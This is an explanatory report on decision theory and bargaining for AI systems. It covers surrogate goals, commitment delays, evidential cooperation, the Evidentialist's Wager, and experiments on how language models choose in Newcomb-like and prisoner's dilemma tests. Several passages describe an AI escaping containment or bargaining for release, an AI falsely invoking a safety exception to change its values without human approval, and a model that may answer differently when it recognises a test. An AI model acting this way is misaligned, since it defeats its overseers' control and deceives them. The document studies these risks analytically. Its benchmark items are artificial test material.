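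An AI that locks its successor into demanding 60% of a resource could do either kind of damage if it leaves no room for a fallback. The order of decisions may matter too. Suppose Bob knows that his AI will soon care about the rock and that Alice will then threaten the rock instead of his money. If he sets the AI's policy on threats beforehand, he doesn't care about the rock himself and can order the AI never to pay to protect it. Alice would then gain nothing by threatening the rock and might go back to threatening his money. An AI that already cared about the rock when it set the policy would take the threats seriously. Some researchers therefore think an agent has to adopt a surrogate goal, such as caring about the rock, before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

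A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI would face later threats without one. DiGiovanni proposes an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot check in with humans, and thinks this would add little risk. However, an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons would have a motive to claim that the exception applied, so the exception's value depends on how well developers can trust the AI's judgement.

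The Center plans to collect such scenarios, which are so far hypothetical, and turn them into a checklist for developers. It also plans to test whether language models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni accepts that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from commitment races in general.

### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol is meant to catch incompatible commitments before they take effect. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent can withdraw it until then. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals the decision only after the delay. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so a driver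 in a game of Chicken cannot safely tell the other that it will not back down. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, swerving is worth −20, and going straight while the other swerves is worth 10. Alice registers a commitment to go straight. A second later, before seeing hers, Bob does the same. Without the delay they would crash, but the delay lets Bob submit a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. She gets 10 and he gets −20, instead of −100 each.

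A further rule lets them use the delay to find a better deal. Bob might offer that if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly admit that she is the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would get −1. In a simple game like Chicken, Bob could have avoided the crash by committing from the start to swerve if he came second. The delay is more useful in complicated disputes, where the parties may need time to discover that their commitments conflict.

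The protocol still rewards speed. If two AIs are dividing 100 units, the one that registers first can demand 90, and the second does better to accept 10 than to fight. The second AI may still refuse, hoping that the first will withdraw or wanting a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted go-between to submit it.

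The hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system. An agent that can bind itself just as credibly outside it can skip the delay, so the system works only if outside commitments are harder to make or less believable. Powerful AIs might set up such a system while none of them knew who would benefit from racing to commit first. It could not help agents that never communicate, since they would have no shared place to register commitments.

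## How much could an AI lose by cooperating with agents it will never meet?

Some researchers think agents that never communicate could still cooperate, even though they can't register commitments or sign a treaty. In multiverse-wide cooperation, also called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps distant agents get what they want because its choice is evidence that similar agents do the same. An AI that reasoned this way from bad estimates could give away much of what it had and get nothing back.

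### From a letter to a universe

The idea grew out of a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts this game. Hofstadter sends 20 people the same letter, and each must reply with C or D without talking to the others. Replying C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, while replying D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each person gets $38 if everyone sends C, but only $5 if everyone sends D.

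Sending D gains a player $5 whatever the others do, so a CDT agent sends D. But Hofstadter has picked people who think alike about odd problems, and his letter tells them so. A player who sends C therefore has reason to expect more Cs from the others, even if they are not exact copies of her. If her sending C is evidence that raises the probability of each other player sending C by x, she can expect 19 × $2 × x = $38x more from them on average. She gives up $5 by not sending D, so sending C is better whenever x is above about 13%.

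Oesterheld argues that agents in a very large universe are in a similar position. Several theories in physics imply that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, perhaps without end. It probably contains agents who reason about such problems much as we do but have different goals. Sometimes an agent can do a lot for other agents' goals while giving up little progress on its own, because it has already achieved most of what it can for itself.

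An agent that cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little suffering is left. It can either do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or do 100 units by other agents' standards by creating a happy society that makes art and does science. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a world full of art, where it could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two agents reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other also helps, and both do better by their own standards even though they never communicate.

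Oesterheld thinks these agents should all adopt the same compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's goals in which nobody favours their own. Agents that favour their own goals miss some of the gains. For example, if two such agents can each take an amount for themselves or give the other slightly more, both will take, and both will end up with less than if they had both given.

An AI that followed this rule exactly, giving equal weight to a thousand sets of values that were all equally easy to serve, would devote only about a thousandth of its resources to its own values.

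CDT agents do not join the scheme because they cannot cause anything in a distant universe. They might, however, bind themselves to cooperate with copies made of them later.

### Trade between agents that model each other

In acausal trade, each side models the other and decides whether to help based on that model. Suppose one AI wants diamonds, a distant one wants gold, and each lives where the other's favourite is easier to make. The first makes gold only if it predicts, from its model of the second, that the second makes diamonds in return. An AI that planned to take without giving would get nothing, because its partner would predict this.

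*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as the special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on their similarity instead of simulating each other. People might be able to practise ECL, but acausal trade that relies on simulations is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

If Alice can help Bob but he can't help her, a trader in her position ignores him, but an agent practising ECL helps him. The agent does so because helping Bob is evidence that some third agent, who can help Alice but gets nothing from her, will help her. ECL therefore has no built-in check against agents who accept help and never give it.

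Treutlein nevertheless sees no sharp line between them. To estimate how a similar but not identical agent will act if you cooperate, you have to work out what it concludes about you while it works out what you conclude about it. Your beliefs about its response are not settled before you choose, and an early commitment could influence them, as in a commitment race. Treutlein quotes a comment by Max Daniel that gives this as one reason for doubting that ECL has practical implications for people. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of the research on ECL, but according to its *Overview*, ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

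### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose an AI loses 1 unit by cooperating and gains 3 if a distant counterpart also cooperates. The counterpart might cooperate whatever the AI does, so the AI should consider only how much its own choice raises the chance of that. If its choice raises the chance by x, cooperating is worth 3x − 1, which is positive only when x is above one third.

An AI that puts x at 50% expects to gain 0.5 for each unit it spends on cooperation. If x is really 5%, it loses 0.85 per unit, so spending 30% of its resources this way loses about a quarter of everything it has. Refusing to cooperate when x really is 50% is a smaller mistake, because the AI forgoes a gain of 0.5 per unit, or 15% of its resources at the same scale. An AI that is unsure whether x is 5% or 50% should cooperate only if it is more than 63% confident in the higher figure.

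The AI might spend more than 30%, because Oesterheld's impartial compromise leaves little for an agent's own goals. An AI that gave away nearly everything on the same mistaken estimate would lose about 85% of what it had. The gift might still help some distant agent, but that would hardly make up for the loss to the people the AI was supposed to serve.

Oesterheld argues that even weak correlations between agents' choices are enough to justify cooperating because there are so many agents. If an AI's cooperation raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more cooperators. That alone does not get the AI past the one-third threshold. If each cooperator helps one agent picked at random from the billion, the extra ten million bring the AI only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 units on average, while the AI gives up 1 unit by cooperating.

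The number of agents matters more if the AI values progress toward its goals no matter who makes it. Suppose half of the billion agents share its values and the other half hold a different set. With links of 1%, the AI's cooperation goes along with cooperation by five million more agents of each kind. Those with different values produce 3 units each for the AI's values, and the like-minded ones give up 1 unit each, for a net gain of 10 million units. The AI's own unit is negligible by comparison. But if its links to agents with different values are only 0.2%, the additional cooperation from those agents produces only 3 million units while the like-minded agents still give up 5 million, a net loss of 2 million.

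So in a large world, the AI can cooperate without losing even if its links to other agents are very weak, as long as its links to agents with other values are at least a third as strong as its links to agents that share its values. An AI whose reasoning resembled only that of near-copies with the same goals would lose by cooperating. Oesterheld doubts that real agents are in this position, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory.

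### How much is there to gain?

Treutlein's model generalises this sum. Each distant agent has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and the agents' goals add up across universes. (This leaves out agents that care about average happiness, for instance.) In a large enough world, a compromise benefits an agent when

$$\sum_{\text{other types}} p(\text{type}) \times \text{gain from that type} \;\geq\; p(\text{own type}) \times \text{loss},$$

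where $p$ is the agent's estimate of how likely a distant agent is to be of each type, and the loss is what its own type gives up by compromising. If each gain is 3 and the loss is 1, other types must make up at least a quarter of the distant agents. An agent that doubts whether some type's choices are linked to its own can simply give that type less weight.

The possible gains also depend on how quickly an agent's goals run into diminishing returns. Treutlein works through a case with two types of agent, each of which can spend its resources on its own goals or the other's. They settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains. In one version, returns are square-root, so an agent needs four times the resources to achieve twice as much. In another, returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount, and each agent has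 a billion units. The gains below come from Treutlein's formulas. The losses are for the case where all the agents of one type make their gifts and the other type gives nothing.

| Chance that a distant agent is of the other type | Square root: gain | Square root: loss | Logarithmic: gain | Logarithmic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 93% | 3% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 9% | 0.5% |

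With square-root returns, the gains nearly vanish once an agent thinks that most others share its values, because it then has less to gain from the other type and also gives less. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" and credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly and a mistake reduces utility very little. At 25%, the agent gives away a quarter of its resources and loses only 1.4% of its utility if it gets nothing back.

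An AI that was nearly satisfied would therefore lose little by being wrong about ECL. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally, as in the earlier calculation, would lose a quarter of its utility by giving away a quarter of its resources.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Nobody knows a general way to calculate how agents' choices are linked, and Oesterheld suspects that no simple method exists. A choice is evidence only about agents who act for the same reasons, so someone who cooperates because of ECL learns nothing about people who think ECL is silly. A player called Dennis also can't adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" and expect the others to follow it, because players who think like him will each make an exception for themselves.

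Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what the AI does. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare and shows that a large group cannot consist mostly of opposites, since two agents who both do the opposite of a third must match each other. If cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For 1,001 agents, that lower limit is −0.00025. The limit applies only to the average, so a particular AI could still be an exception. The AI will also never see what the distant agents did, so it cannot learn from experience that an estimate of 50% should have been 5%.

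The AI also has to guess what distant agents want. Oesterheld suggests looking at how biological and cultural evolution shape values, but accepts that this gives weak evidence. If cooperators' help is useful to recipients only half the time, the expected return falls from 3 units to 1.5, and the threshold rises from one third to two thirds.

Even agents that know one another's goals must agree on a split without talking. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units they spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so he gets √(2x) when one agent spends x units on them, and the amounts from the two agents add up. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 8 + 3 = 11 and he gets 2 + 2 = 4.

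Alice and Bob would both be better off if each spent the same amount, anywhere between 1.25 and 2.5 units, on Bob's goals. If they disagree about the split, with Alice spending 1.25 and Bob 2.5, Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets about 3.8, so they lose little, whereas in a commitment race such a disagreement could start a war. Alice loses more if she wrongly expects Bob to take part. If she spends 2 units on his goals and he spends nothing on hers, she gets 8 instead of 10.

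The method of choosing the split can also cause losses. One proposal is to put all the agents' utilities on a common scale, for example by giving them equal variance, and maximise their sum. Treutlein points out that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution.

That solution requires a starting point, which is what each side would get without a deal. In one of Treutlein's games, both players get 3 if each pursues its own interests. If the starting point is instead the threats each would choose to improve its bargaining position, one player ends up with 2.5 and the other with 4.75. An AI that imagined the bargain this way could accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal. Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes any, but leaves the choice of starting point open.

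Some agents might also do better by cooperating only with each other. An AI that expected everyone to join a general compromise would then be helping agents who had left it out. Treutlein shows that there is always an arrangement no group would want to leave, provided that each agent's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each agent's actions, and that outsiders would respond to a group's leaving in the way that is worst for the group. Sometimes, though, every such arrangement makes someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

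#### Counting observers

Treutlein's condition depends on how common the AI's own type is, and the AI has only itself as a sample. Its existence is some evidence that agents like it are common. The strength of that evidence depends on the same disputed rules that determine how seriously an agent should take the idea that a simulator has made many copies of it.

With the same gain of 3 and loss of 1, if one way of counting implies that 40% of distant agents have other values, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 for each distant agent. If another implies 10%, it is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 = −0.6, even though the AI could have the same evidence and decision theory in both cases. Counting is harder still if the universe is infinite, because the totals are then infinite. Treutlein's model avoids this by assuming a finite number of agents.

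#### Committing or just acting

Supporters of EDT can disagree about what practising ECL involves. An agent might do something cooperative when the chance arises, or it might commit to cooperating with others who make the same commitment.

Oesterheld shows why this matters with a variation on Hofstadter's game. As you post your C, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. You now learn almost nothing new about them from your own choice, and you will get $7 if you send D and $2 if you send C. If the postal worker says something like this to everyone, they all send D and get $5 each. If they had all committed beforehand to ignoring the postal worker, they would have got $38 each.

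Treutlein's model assumes a commitment of this kind, which the agents do not revise as they learn more about their circumstances. Committing preserves the link between the agents, but it exposes an AI to the same problem as updateless agents. If it committed when it put x at 50% and later finds good reason to put it at 5%, it will keep giving anyway. An AI that decides case by case can stop, but its choices may be linked to fewer agents, because fewer will be in the same situation with the same information.

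### The Evidentialist's Wager

This can affect even an AI that is not convinced of EDT. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent should often act as EDT recommends even if it thinks CDT is probably right.

The main example is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure in place of money. One box always holds one dose. The other holds ten if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise. Taking both boxes saves one more life by CDT's standard, but taking only the second saves about nine more by EDT's if the predictor is nearly perfect.

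Suppose that a million similar agents across the universe face the same choice. Your choice does not affect theirs, so under CDT the stakes are still one life. Under EDT, your choice also counts as evidence about theirs, so the stakes are about nine million lives if their choices are perfectly correlated with yours. An agent that weighs each theory's stakes by its confidence in the theory takes one box if its credence in EDT is above about one in nine million. Without the other agents, the threshold would be 10%.

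The argument also works for FDT, but only if the agent cares about what happens to the other agents. It would not apply to an AI that wanted only to protect its own hardware. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, wherever they were, would count as altruistic for this purpose.

MacAskill and colleagues list several steps in their argument that someone could question. One is the claim that an agent should hedge between decision theories. To defend it, they describe a case where the opaque box holds a million doses or nothing and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would leave the gum, since that is all they would lose if CDT is right. They also imagine a $5 book from the far future that proves which decision theory is correct. Buying it seems sensible before a decision about ten lives, but each theory on its own implies that the $5 is wasted, because the theory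 already settles what to do. Another step is the assumption that the stakes under two theories can be compared on one scale. This looks easy when the stakes are lives, but not every choice has such a convenient unit.

Critics point out that some of the agents who reason as you do may want the opposite of what you want, so evidence that they will succeed is bad news. If these "evil twins" are as common as like-minded agents, the two groups cancel out, and the stakes by EDT's standard fall back to your own boxes. The numbers are unlikely to be exactly equal, but that does not help an agent that has no idea which group is larger. Supporters reply that an agent knows of at least one being with both its values and its way of reasoning, itself, and that such values and reasoning probably go together to some extent. Even a small surplus of like-minded agents would then be enough. If 51% of the million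 were like-minded and 49% were opposites, the threshold would be about one in 180,000.

The Wager also resembles Pascal's argument for believing in God, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Oesterheld argues that ECL itself avoids this problem because weak links to many separate agents add up, just as someone who draws many balls from a box, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, can be almost sure of drawing some blue ones. This defence doesn't work for the Wager, because if EDT is false, it is false for all million agents at once. A one-in-nine-million credence in EDT is therefore a single unlikely bet.

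The Wager magnifies the effect of errors in an AI's estimates. In the earlier example with a billion agents, cooperating gained 10 million units when the links to agents with other values were 1%, but lost 2 million when they were 0.2%. An AI that was 99.99% confident in CDT would still choose based on such figures, because only 1 unit is at stake under CDT. Giving an AI mostly causal reasoning would therefore not protect it from mistakes about ECL unless it also refused to hedge between decision theories.

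### Would an indifferent AI spare humanity?

Some people suggest that even a superintelligence with no interest in humans, such as one that wants only paperclips, would leave humanity a few stars, because agents that follow FDT and related theories cooperate with one another.

Critics answer that these agents cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent would take both boxes if someone had filled the opaque one without predicting its choice. It would also defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless it expected to meet many agents that would punish it for defecting.

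Suppose people have the paperclip AI locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, decide there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and let it out because a quarter of the universe on average is better than nothing. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. The AI can see that its honesty made no difference to their decision, so it would lose half its paperclips and gain nothing by keeping its word. The bargain could work only if people could tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, and anyone who understood its mind that well could probably build an AI that wanted to help them. Critics also expect that a real superintelligence would break out without making a deal.

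A smaller request, such as one star system, might seem safer because it is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources the AI could reach. Giving it up would be worthwhile if the chance that the AI's release had depended on doing so were even slightly larger than that. Critics think a superintelligence could rule this out by studying how the people made their decision. It would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses in a row all landing heads. The critics are guessing how certain a mind can become, and the case against a small gift is weaker than the case against sharing half the universe. An AI with logarithmic returns to resources would hardly notice the loss of one star system.

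Distant agents who care about species like ours might also make paperclips where they live in exchange for the AI sparing us. They would have to produce more than the AI could from whatever resources humans kept. They would also have many other uses for their own resources, and could support flourishing civilisations with less in universes where a friendly AI was already in charge. Critics find it more plausible that the AI would store records of human minds and sell them to aliens it met later. Any survivors would then owe their lives to the aliens' compassion far more than to the AI's decision theory.

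## What do present AI systems do when choices are linked?

Researchers have to infer a language model's decision theory from its answers to questions and its moves in games. The most thorough set of questions, now called DTBench, began as a 2024 dataset by Oesterheld and several co-authors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems in it. Of these, 407 have correct answers and measure ability, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 measure attitude, meaning what the model itself would choose, typically where CDT and EDT disagree.

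The 2024 study found that models with higher ability scores tended to side with EDT. Oesterheld and co-authors checked whether all models lean towards EDT equally and abler ones are just better at working out what it recommends. They grouped questions about the same scenario and found that a model's overall ability still predicted its leaning after they allowed for how well it understood that scenario.

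Newer models answer nearly all of the ability questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Their index combines these questions with two tests that models still find hard. One measures how well a model judges philosophical arguments, and the other measures whether its stated beliefs are consistent (for example, it should not think "A and B" more likely than A alone). The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. A model may therefore know what each decision theory recommends and still be unreliable at judging which one is right.

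Anthropic ran DTBench on its own models for the system card of Claude Mythos 5, a report published alongside the model. More capable models again agreed with EDT more often, as did models that Anthropic let think for longer. But DTBench only scores agreement with CDT and EDT, and FDT gives the same answer as EDT on most of the questions.

To distinguish a preference for EDT from one for FDT, Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their shared answer ten times. Anthropic suggests that the trend towards EDT may be better described as a trend towards FDT.

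In one transcript Mythos 5 faced XOR blackmail, the scheme in which an EDT agent pays $100 million because refusing would be bad news. It declined to pay, reasoning that an agent disposed to refuse receives the letter only when there really is a scandal. But the model recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted the expected answer. A real extortionist would be unlikely to use a textbook example, and Anthropic acknowledges that the choice may partly reflect the model's awareness that this was a test.

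FDT does not explain every answer either. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, examined 17 on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not always choose EDT's answer. On 13 of them FDT recommends the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT cannot explain the difference. Cooper left out another 16 questions that also measure something else. One question of this kind describes an AI assistant that notices that a programmer's code will train an agent to behave as CDT recommends, and asks whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no four times out of four. That counts as choosing CDT's answer, though a model could answer no just because it thinks the matter is not worth a warning.

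### Playing against a similar model

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models' choices rather than their opinions. Each model was told how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and chose whether to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters collected ten answers at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

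The scores changed most models' behaviour. Six of the nine, including Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning, as a CDT agent would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less often as the score rose, until it never cooperated. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

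The cooperating models mostly seem to have pursued their own payoffs. Another model checked their written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Appeals to the player's own payoff were common at every score, while concern for the two players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

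The experimenters describe this behaviour with a formula. It assumes that if a player changes its move, the other player makes the same change with probability b, the similarity score, and otherwise keeps its original move. Suppose joint cooperation pays 1 each, joint defection pays 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. If both are defecting, a player that switches to cooperating has an expected payoff of b × 1 − (1 − b) × 1 = 2b − 1, which is positive when b is above 50%. Models that reasoned for longer followed the formula more closely.

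The formula's results are only as reliable as the similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the experimenters described the same measure as difference instead of similarity. When the models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated each other as very alike.

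An AI would make a similar mistake if it helped distant agents because of a poor estimate of how closely their choices are linked to its own. In a negotiation between AI systems, a rival that meant to defect could deliberately cause this mistake by supplying a high score.

### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) studies how training can change both a model's choices and its opinions. RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two instances of Kimi K2.6 that read the same prompt.

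In one of them, two stalls sell the same goods at a fair, and each must hold or cut its price. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both cut, each gets 0. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points (10 in some prompts) and the other loses 1. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the set-up. At the start of training, it reasoned back and forth at length, then held its price because its copy would do the same.

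At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. An answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other answers in its group. Training then made answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose 90% of the answers in a large group hold. An answer that holds gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and one that slashes gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9, so training discourages holding and encourages slashing. Slashing earns 1 point more than holding whatever share of the group holds. If every answer holds, each one's reward equals the average, so training doesn't reinforce holding, even though that outcome is best for the group. The researchers stopped training after 70 steps, when the results had settled. By then, Kimi's average reward had gone down.

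This comparison holds the other answers fixed, as a CDT agent does with its copy's choice. Bell and co-authors proved in 2021 that when rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action taken, certain learning algorithms can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT if they explore enough.

Slashing does not always indicate CDT, however, because EDT can recommend it too. Language models choose with some randomness, so two copies with the same probability of holding may still choose differently. If Kimi knew exactly how often it holds, it would learn nothing new about its copy from its own choice, and EDT would recommend slashing. If it instead considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, deciding to hold would raise its estimate of the chance that its copy holds to two thirds, and deciding to slash would lower it to one third. Holding would then be worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3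 × 1 = 1/3, and slashing 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT would still recommend slashing. With these payoffs, EDT recommends holding only if Kimi expects to be fairly consistent in its choices but does not know which option it tends to choose. One commenter on the study thought that FDT should probably recommend slashing here as well.

Training also changed Kimi's opinions, which is more surprising, since learning theory already predicted that it would learn to slash. When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often in 1,000 samples after training as it had before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and only 2 the other way. Just 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and the rest were about stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others join in) or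 abstract questions. Kimi's ability score barely changed and stayed just under 90%, so it had not simply become confused about what the theories recommend.

Kimi expressed the new opinion in answer to some questions but not others. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it agreed in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, the forum where many supporters of FDT write, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. In its reasoning, it often came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

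#### Do the answers predict what a model would do?

For comparison, the researchers put the same open question to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model named FDT in all 100 of its answers, though Fable 5 often added that it favoured that family of theories more generally. One commenter doubted that such answers reveal a settled preference, because a language model can take on many characters and may give the answer it expects the user to want. The commenter argued that people who bring up FDT usually favour it. The researchers' question did not mention FDT, which weakens this objection. But in another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the ordinary wording, and only one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

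Even a stable opinion might not affect what a model does at work. On one set of office tasks, models failed to apply the relevant idea from game theory when the task did not point to it, even though they could explain it when asked directly. The experiments with Kimi and the similarity scores also used only points as stakes. A model that cooperates with its copy for a point might act differently if it controlled a company's money or a country's weapons, and nobody can safely test this.

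The Kimi study gives direct evidence that further training can change one model's views. Seventy steps on 32 prompts were enough to change many of Kimi's answers. The researchers did not train Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way, so those models' unanimous support for FDT might be sturdier than Kimi's opinions or just as easy to change.

The researchers chose a very simplified set-up to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that a developer would train a commercial model on games that directly mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might create a much weaker and noisier pressure towards CDT, although there could be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they have not yet tested ways of preventing it.

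Developers could also avoid the effect by grading each copy on the pair's total. Each copy would then earn 2 if both held, 1 if only one held, and 0 if both slashed, so training would favour holding. The researchers think AI companies probably already grade teams of cooperating agents this way. One of DTBench's developers argues that the drift of stronger models towards EDT is a sign that companies have not yet done much of the training that pushes models towards CDT. If so, the trend could reverse when they do.

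### Threats and binding commitments

Researchers have done less work on how models respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal in which burnt money replaces the painted rock. Bob's agent should give in as often when Alice threatens to burn $100, which would hurt only her, as when she threatens to spend it on advertisements attacking his business.

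The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same. They tried several ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure in which the model first detects a harmless threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding harmful one, and finally responds to the rewritten version
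- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

Each step of the three-step procedure starts afresh, so the model that responds never receives the original threat. It therefore cannot refuse to give in on the grounds that nothing bad would really happen to Bob.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did far better than the prompt. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's response unchanged whenever it detects no harmless threat. The other methods had strong side effects in some tests. The experiments fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and the models could only give in or refuse. Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money, which may be hard for her to check when the model has extra code around it.

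The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing models for reckless commitments, especially those that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are arrangements that make a failed negotiation less destructive. DiGiovanni lists several failures to look for. A model might make or recommend such a commitment, perhaps because a user asked for one. It might not suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or might commit itself in a high-stakes decision without looking into the alternatives, even though it has the time and tools. The center plans to make the tests more realistic in stages, from conversations, to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, to simulated diplomacy and conflict.

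This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first evaluations, but a staff shortage is holding the programme back, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). DiGiovanni's guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), discusses which mistakes are clear enough to count, which is hard to settle because a model can have legitimate reasons to turn down an SPI.

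DiGiovanni has the impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that high scores on Newcomb-like questions do not carry over to bargaining problems where commitments clash. DiGiovanni also thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. Even rare failures could matter, since one irrevocable commitment can be enough for a disaster. DiGiovanni is unsure how much evidence from current models will apply to future ones.

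### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Until recently, research on these games was theoretical and dealt with particular programs that people had written. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested programs written by language models. The models' code analysed the opponent's program and adapted its strategy accordingly. Present systems can therefore already write agents whose choices depend on reading another agent's decision procedure. Extortion and commitment races between transparent agents would require this ability.

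It is easier to write such a program than to be sure what it will do when paired with another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome of every pairing among eight simple programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote the others. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified them.

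The researchers chose the eight programs, so the results don't show which ones an AI would pick for itself. But they show that current AI can help prove how two simple programs will treat each other, and an agent would need that kind of assurance before relying on another's commitment. A large language model is much harder to analyse than any of these programs, so an AI that wanted others to trust its promises might do better to have a short program negotiate for it than to let others inspect its weights.

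## Would a capable agent correct its own decision theory?

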